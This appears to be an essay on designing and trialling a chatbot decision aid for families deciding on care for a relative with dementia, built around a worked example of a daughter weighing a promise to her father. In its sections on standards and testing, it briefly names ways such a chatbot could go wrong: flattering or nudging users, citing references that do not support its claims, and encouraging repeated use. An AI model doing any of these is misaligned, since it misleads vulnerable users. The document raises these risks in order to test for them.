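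If Derek could not decide, whoever decided for him would have to act in his best interests and still involve him as far as possible. Allan and colleagues wrote their workbook for that situation. They advise relatives to follow the person's earlier wishes where they can, and otherwise to consider the person's values and which option offers the best quality of life. The rest of this example assumes that Derek can take part.

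### The options

Ruth has mentioned one option, and the 2000 workbook has two. Some of the people Lord and colleagues interviewed wanted more. After seeing an earlier leaflet, one daughter asked, "Why is it so much about care homes?" The chatbot would use a list that its developers had checked in advance:

- carry on as now, and look at the question again on an agreed date;
- make the house safer, for instance with a gas safety valve, handrails and an alarm;
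- bring in paid help, from a few visits a week to a live-in carer;
- try a short stay in a care home;
- move to extra care housing, where Derek would have his own flat and help with washing and dressing;
- move permanently to a care home.

Ruth can combine some of these options, and the order matters. The Alzheimer's Society warns that moving more than once can be disorientating, so extra care housing could be a poor choice if Derek is likely to need a care home a year later. A short stay would give Ruth a rest and let Derek find out what a care home is like, but some people never go back to their own house. He should know beforehand what the stay is for and whether he can return. Stirling, Leggett and colleagues (2012) thought temporary care difficult enough to need its own decision aid, as discussed in *Decision aids for respite service choices by carers of people with dementia*.

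The option "Carry on as now" has an end date because Ruth could lose the choice by waiting. In *Entangled in uncertainty*, an interview study, carers who had made "naive" promises never to use a care home tended to put off the move until the last moment. If Ruth waits until Derek breaks a hip, she may have to find a home within days. It would be better to carry on until 1 March and visit two homes with him in the meantime.

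### Effects on each person

Developers of a decision aid for knee treatment can say what happens to 100 similar people. The chatbot should tell Ruth that nobody has figures of that quality for a case like Derek's.

**Derek.** Capatu, Fastl and colleagues (2025), in *Health-related quality of life among nursing home residents*, surveyed 190 residents of three homes. Their average quality of life was 60.1 out of 100, compared with 54.8 for similar people living at home, though the difference could be chance. Residents scored autonomy lowest. The comparison doesn't show the effect of moving, because the two groups may have differed from the start. *Changes in cognitive functioning and quality of life after relocation* followed Swiss residents over time, but had no measurements from before they moved. Since people often move because their health has got worse, a later decline may have little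 to do with the home. Ruth can fairly conclude that Derek would lose some independence by moving, and that nobody knows whether his life would be better or worse overall.

Ruth may expect to feel better once somebody else is looking after him. *Factors contributing to the mental health outcomes of carers* (Camões-Costa, Loganathan and colleagues, 2022) found that some carers feel great relief after the move. But in one study it cites, depression and anxiety did not improve significantly, and the share of carers taking medicine for anxiety rose from 14.6% to 19%. Carers did better when staff kept them informed and involved them. *Effect of Types of Dementia Care on Quality of Life* found that people caring at home had a lower quality of life than people whose relative lived in a facility, but both groups had moderate to severe depression.

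**Everyone else.** Ruth has a teenage son, and a brother, Neil, who lives 200 miles away. In *Care Deliberations of Family Carers of People Living With Dementia*, a daughter called Sonja felt she had betrayed her father's trust by moving him. She also felt relieved, and she had not wanted her children to be anxious about coming home from school. The chatbot should ask about Ruth's son, because she may think it selfish to mention him.

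The cost depends on where Derek lives and what he owns, so a general figure would probably mislead her. The chatbot can instead explain that the local authority must assess his needs, and hers as a carer, free of charge.

### Facts, values and obligations

By this stage Ruth has said a good many things, and they need different kinds of answer.

| What Ruth says | What it is | What the chatbot does |
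|---|---|---|
| "He isn't safe on his own." | A factual claim | Asks how the falls happened; suggests an occupational therapist's visit |
| "He'd hate it there." | A prediction about Derek | Asks when he last said so; suggests they visit a home together |
| "I want to be his daughter again, not his nurse." | A value | Asks what she would do with him if she had the time |
| "I promised him." | An obligation | Asks what she promised, and why he wanted it |
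| "Neil says it would be selfish." | Another person's moral judgment | Asks for Neil's reasons, and how much care he could provide |

A therapist can help with the first remark, and Derek is the best authority on the second. Ruth can settle the third herself. The fourth is different, because how strongly she feels about the promise does not determine what she owes him.

The chatbot should not assume that she feels guilty, either. *Pre-decision regret before transition of dependents with severe dementia to long-term care* found obligation, shame and regret before the decision in interviews from Oslo, the Balkans and Tshwane in South Africa, but not in those with Saami families.

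### The promise as one more weight

The obvious exercise is a weighted average, as in the knee example. Suppose Ruth scores three of the options from 0 to 100.

| | Weight | Carry on as now | Paid help at home | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek's safety | 40% | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Derek's wish to stay at home | 30% | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Ruth's health and work | 30% | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| **Total** | | **38** | **63** | **69** |

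The care home wins by six points, but the promise isn't in the table. Suppose Ruth adds it as a fourth attribute, on which the care home scores 0 and the other options score 100. If its weight is *p*, and the other weights shrink to make room, then:

- paid help scores 63(1 − *p*) + 100*p*;
- the care home scores 69(1 − *p*).

The two scores are equal when *p* is 6/106, or about 5.7%. If Ruth gives the promise a weight of 5%, the care home still scores higher. If she gives it 10%, paid help scores higher, by 66.7 to 62.1. She can hardly know whether her promise to her father should count for 5% or 10% of the decision.

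The table may also count Derek's wish to stay at home twice, because that wish has its own row and is presumably why he wanted the promise. To check, Ruth can imagine that he would be equally happy in either place. If breaking her word would still trouble her, the promise matters separately.

A deeper problem is that the weight measures how much Ruth cares about the promise, not how strongly it binds her. Derek can release her from it. If he says he would rather live somewhere with people around, the promise no longer counts against a move, even though Ruth's priorities haven't changed.

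### The promise as a constraint

Ruth could instead treat the promise as a veto. The chatbot would remove the care home from the list, and she would compare what was left. This respects the promise and works as long as one of the remaining options is tolerable. But suppose Derek refuses paid carers and won't consider extra care housing. Ruth would then have little choice but to carry on as now, which is making her ill. The veto would rule out the care home even if Derek were walking into the road every night. Few people who make such a promise mean it to cover that, and few parents would hold them to it.

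Allan and colleagues deal with this by having relatives ask where the person would want to live and then, "Is this wish still feasible?" In one of their examples, Frank's aunt used to say she didn't want to go into a nursing home. She can no longer cope alone but has refused all help, and Frank leans towards a facility. The feasibility question is a good one, but an exhausted relative may answer "no" too soon, so the chatbot should also ask what Ruth has already tried.

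A better approach is to treat the promise as binding under certain conditions. Ruth does not propose a permanent move while there is another arrangement that she and Derek can both live with, unless he releases her. To find out whether those conditions hold, the chatbot asks:

- What exactly did you say, and what was he afraid of?
- Did either of you think about what should happen if you became ill?
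- Does he know how hard you are finding this?
- If you couldn't keep the promise, what would you still owe him?

The answer to the first question may change the options. If Derek was afraid of being forgotten, a home near Ruth's work that she visited most evenings might respect more of what he wanted than carers he doesn't know. The last question is there because a good reason for breaking a promise does not remove every obligation the promise created. Ruth might still owe him an honest explanation and a say in which home he moves to. In a weighted average, the promise would have no further effect once the care home had scored highest.

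Conditions could make promises too easy to escape, since most people can find a reason when a promise becomes inconvenient. So Ruth has to try the alternatives and talk to Derek before she decides that the promise no longer holds. People who think that only Derek can release her will still disagree with this approach if he refuses, and the chatbot should tell her about this disagreement.

### Finding her limit and showing the fit

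Ruth also has to work out how much care she can give, and the threshold technique suits this question. The chatbot asks her to imagine that paid carers come every evening and that she sleeps at Derek's house one night a week, then asks whether she could keep that up for a year. If she says yes, it tries two nights, then three. If two nights is the most she could manage, she can take that answer to Neil or a social worker, who would find it more useful than a weight of 30% on her health and work.

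This choice of exercise has a price, because the chatbot gives up the kind of calculated total that did best in the trials Witteman and colleagues reviewed. It can still show Ruth how the options fit what she said:

> Carrying on as now takes three nights a week, and you said you could manage two. Paid help would keep you within two nights and keep your promise, if your father accepts the carers and you can get enough hours. A permanent move would also keep you within your limit, but it would break your promise unless he agrees to it. You haven't told me what either of you thinks of extra care housing, so I can't say how well that fits.

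Ruth can correct any of this. The chatbot then asks what would change her mind. She might say a third fall, or Neil offering to take Derek for one week a month. The chatbot puts her answers in a written summary with the review date, so that she can check her decision against them in March. If nothing would change her mind, she has probably already decided, and help with telling Derek would be more useful than another exercise.

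### When the chatbot should give its own view

The chatbot should object at once, without being asked, if Ruth is about to wrong someone, for instance by passing off a permanent move as a two-week stay.

On the rest of the decision it should wait until she asks. If she asks in her first message, it can explain that it knows too little to be much use yet and offer an opinion after a few questions. If she has been through the options and still wants one, refusing would be unhelpful. Several carers in *Entangled in uncertainty* felt deep relief when a professional decided that the move had become unavoidable. A chatbot's verdict might bring the same relief, which is a reason for caution, because the chatbot has never met Derek and won't be there if it turns out to be wrong. Its opinion could run like this:

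> This is my opinion, and I have only heard your side. I don't think your promise means you have to carry on until you are ill, but I think it does mean talking to your father before you choose anything, and trying paid help first. If he has already told you he would rather move than have carers in the house, I would think differently.

The chatbot calls this an opinion, gives its reasons and names a fact that would change the opinion. The opinion should also stay the same whichever way Ruth is leaning, and developers can check this by running her case twice with opposite hints about her leaning.

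### Which of the standards carry over

Version 5.0 of the international standards has 17 criteria in its two compulsory tiers. For a chatbot that helps with moral questions, five can stay as they are, nine need new wording and three no longer apply. The table also includes the optional rules on conflicts of interest.

| Criterion | Result | Wording for a chatbot, or comment |
|---|---|---|
| States the decision | Unchanged | Includes who is entitled to make it |
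| Identifies the people it is for | Unchanged | Here, relatives of someone who can still take part |
| Lists the options, including no change | Unchanged | "No change" has a review date |
| Uses the best available evidence | Unchanged | |
| Describes how potential users helped to develop it | Unchanged | Here, users include people with dementia |
| Describes the health condition | Reworded | Describes the situation and everyone it affects |
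| Describes benefits | Reworded | Describes benefits for each person affected |
| Describes harms | Reworded | Describes harms for each person affected, and any wrong done to them |
| Asks what matters most, or describes the consequences | Reworded | Does both, and asks separately about obligations |
| Presents options in a balanced way | Reworded | Favours no acceptable option across many conversations; states moral objections openly |
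| Reports who funded it | Reworded | Names the company behind the model and how it makes money |
| Cites its evidence | Reworded | Links each factual claim to a passage that supports it |
| Gives a date | Reworded | Gives the date of the facts and the version of the model |
| States its update policy | Reworded | Promises new tests whenever the model, instructions or facts change |
| Three criteria for screening tests | Lapse | There is no test to explain |
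| *Optional:* nobody behind the aid gains or loses by what users choose | Reworded | Nor by how long or how often they talk |

**Conflicts of interest** are different for chatbots. A company that makes artificial knees gains if patients choose surgery. A chatbot company probably has no stake in where Derek lives, unless care homes pay it for advertising or referrals, but it may gain if Ruth comes back every night to talk about him. The optional rule should be compulsory for chatbots, because users can't see these incentives in the answers they get.

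**Balance** can no longer mean equal detail for every option, since the lie about a fortnight's stay should not be presented with as many advantages as the truth. It still applies to the acceptable options and the people involved. A conversation that mentioned Ruth's tiredness ten times and Derek's wishes once would be unbalanced, even if it fairly described each kind of care.

**Citations** should link to the exact passage so that Ruth or a reviewer can check them, because a language model can attach a real reference to a claim it does not support. The **update policy** has to cover the model as well as the evidence, because a new version of the model can change the advice even without new research.

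Printed aids often fall short on the same points. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, only 24 of 51 aids met all seven essential criteria that apply outside screening. The aids most often missed the criteria for update policy, funding source and complete citations.

### Text that is new every time

Even with better wording, reviewers would need to read many conversations to check some of these criteria. Suppose the chatbot leaves out the option of paid help in one conversation in 500. A reviewer who read 100 conversations would have an 82% chance of never seeing the omission. Reviewers would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Software could search that many for a missing option, but it would be much worse at detecting that the chatbot had described the care home slightly too favorably.

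In Ruth's case, the developers could fix the list of options, the evidence about each person and the four questions about the promise in advance. The model would still write the follow-up questions, the summary and any opinion. It could most easily flatter or nudge her in these parts, and fixing the other text does little to prevent that.

Developers can test the free parts by changing one detail at a time. They could replace Derek with a mother, or Ruth with a son, and run each version several hundred times. If sons hear more about paid help and daughters hear more about duty, the chatbot is biased, even if each conversation looks reasonable on its own.

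### A trial that would test it

The trial would recruit people who are deciding about care for a relative with early dementia, along with the relative. Aworinde, Ellis-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A mixed methods feasibility evaluation of a shared decision-making intervention*, have already studied people with dementia living at home together with their carers and health professionals. Everyone would get the same booklet of checked facts, and the researchers would randomly assign each family to one of three groups:

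- **the guided chatbot**, which follows the steps above;
- **an ordinary chatbot**, which uses the same language model and has the same facts but no steps;
- **a printed decision aid**, with the same questions and exercise on paper.

The main comparison, between the two chatbots, would show whether the steps help. Comparing the guided chatbot with the printed aid would show whether conversation adds anything to a good worksheet. The researchers would have to use the same version of the model throughout, and the results would apply only to that version.

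**The main outcome** is the share of carers whose choice conflicts with their own values. Before Ruth uses anything, an interviewer who doesn't know which group she is in would ask what she could not accept, what she feels bound to do and what matters most to her. The interviewer would repeat the questions just before she decides, since she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Two assessors, who also don't know her group, would then judge whether her choice fits the later answers. Comparing the earlier and later answers would show whether either chatbot had moved people's priorities in one direction.

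Suppose that 20% of choices in the ordinary chatbot group conflict with the carer's values, and that the guided chatbot reduces this to 16%, the same 4-point fall that Witteman and colleagues found for explicit exercises. The 20% is an assumption. The number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84] ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)²

This comes to 7.84 × 0.2944 ÷ 0.0016, or **about 1,440 people per group**. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the steps made no difference, there would be a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

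A trial with three groups would need about 4,300 carers, or about 5,400 if a fifth of them dropped out, whereas the DECIDE trial had 41. If 40% of choices conflicted with people's values to begin with, detecting a fall of 4 points would take about 2,300 carers per group. A trial with 200 per group could detect a fall from 20% to 10%, but nothing in the existing research suggests an effect that large. Recruiting thousands of families would probably mean working through charities and online, which might miss the people who most need help.

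The other outcomes for carers would be knowledge, decisional conflict, depression and regret. For the relatives, researchers would measure quality of life, falls, emergency admissions to hospital and whether they felt listened to. The plan should state in advance how much worse the relatives could fare before the trial counts as a failure. Otherwise a chatbot that made carers' lives easier but left their relatives worse off could pass.

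The trial should also record whether people talk to their families more or less, because the tool has failed at its first step if Ruth discusses Derek with the chatbot instead of with him. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were asked before and after whether they would choose an AI or a person for discussing personal issues. The conversations shifted these preferences even among people who had not chosen AI emotional support.

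**Follow-up** would take place straight after the session, at ten weeks and at a year. The researchers would measure knowledge and decisional conflict at the first two. Ten weeks was long enough for the DECIDE trial to measure conflict, but many families won't have decided by then, so the researchers would judge the match with values when each family decides. They would wait the full year to measure regret and the relatives' quality of life. Derek's dementia will probably have progressed by then whatever Ruth chooses, so the researchers should compare the groups with one another, not with how the relatives were at the start.

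When they publish, the researchers could follow *Standards for UNiversal reporting of patient Decision Aid Evaluations*, a 26-item checklist for trials of decision aids. For a chatbot, they should also publish the model's version, its full instructions, and a random sample of conversations from families who agree to share them.
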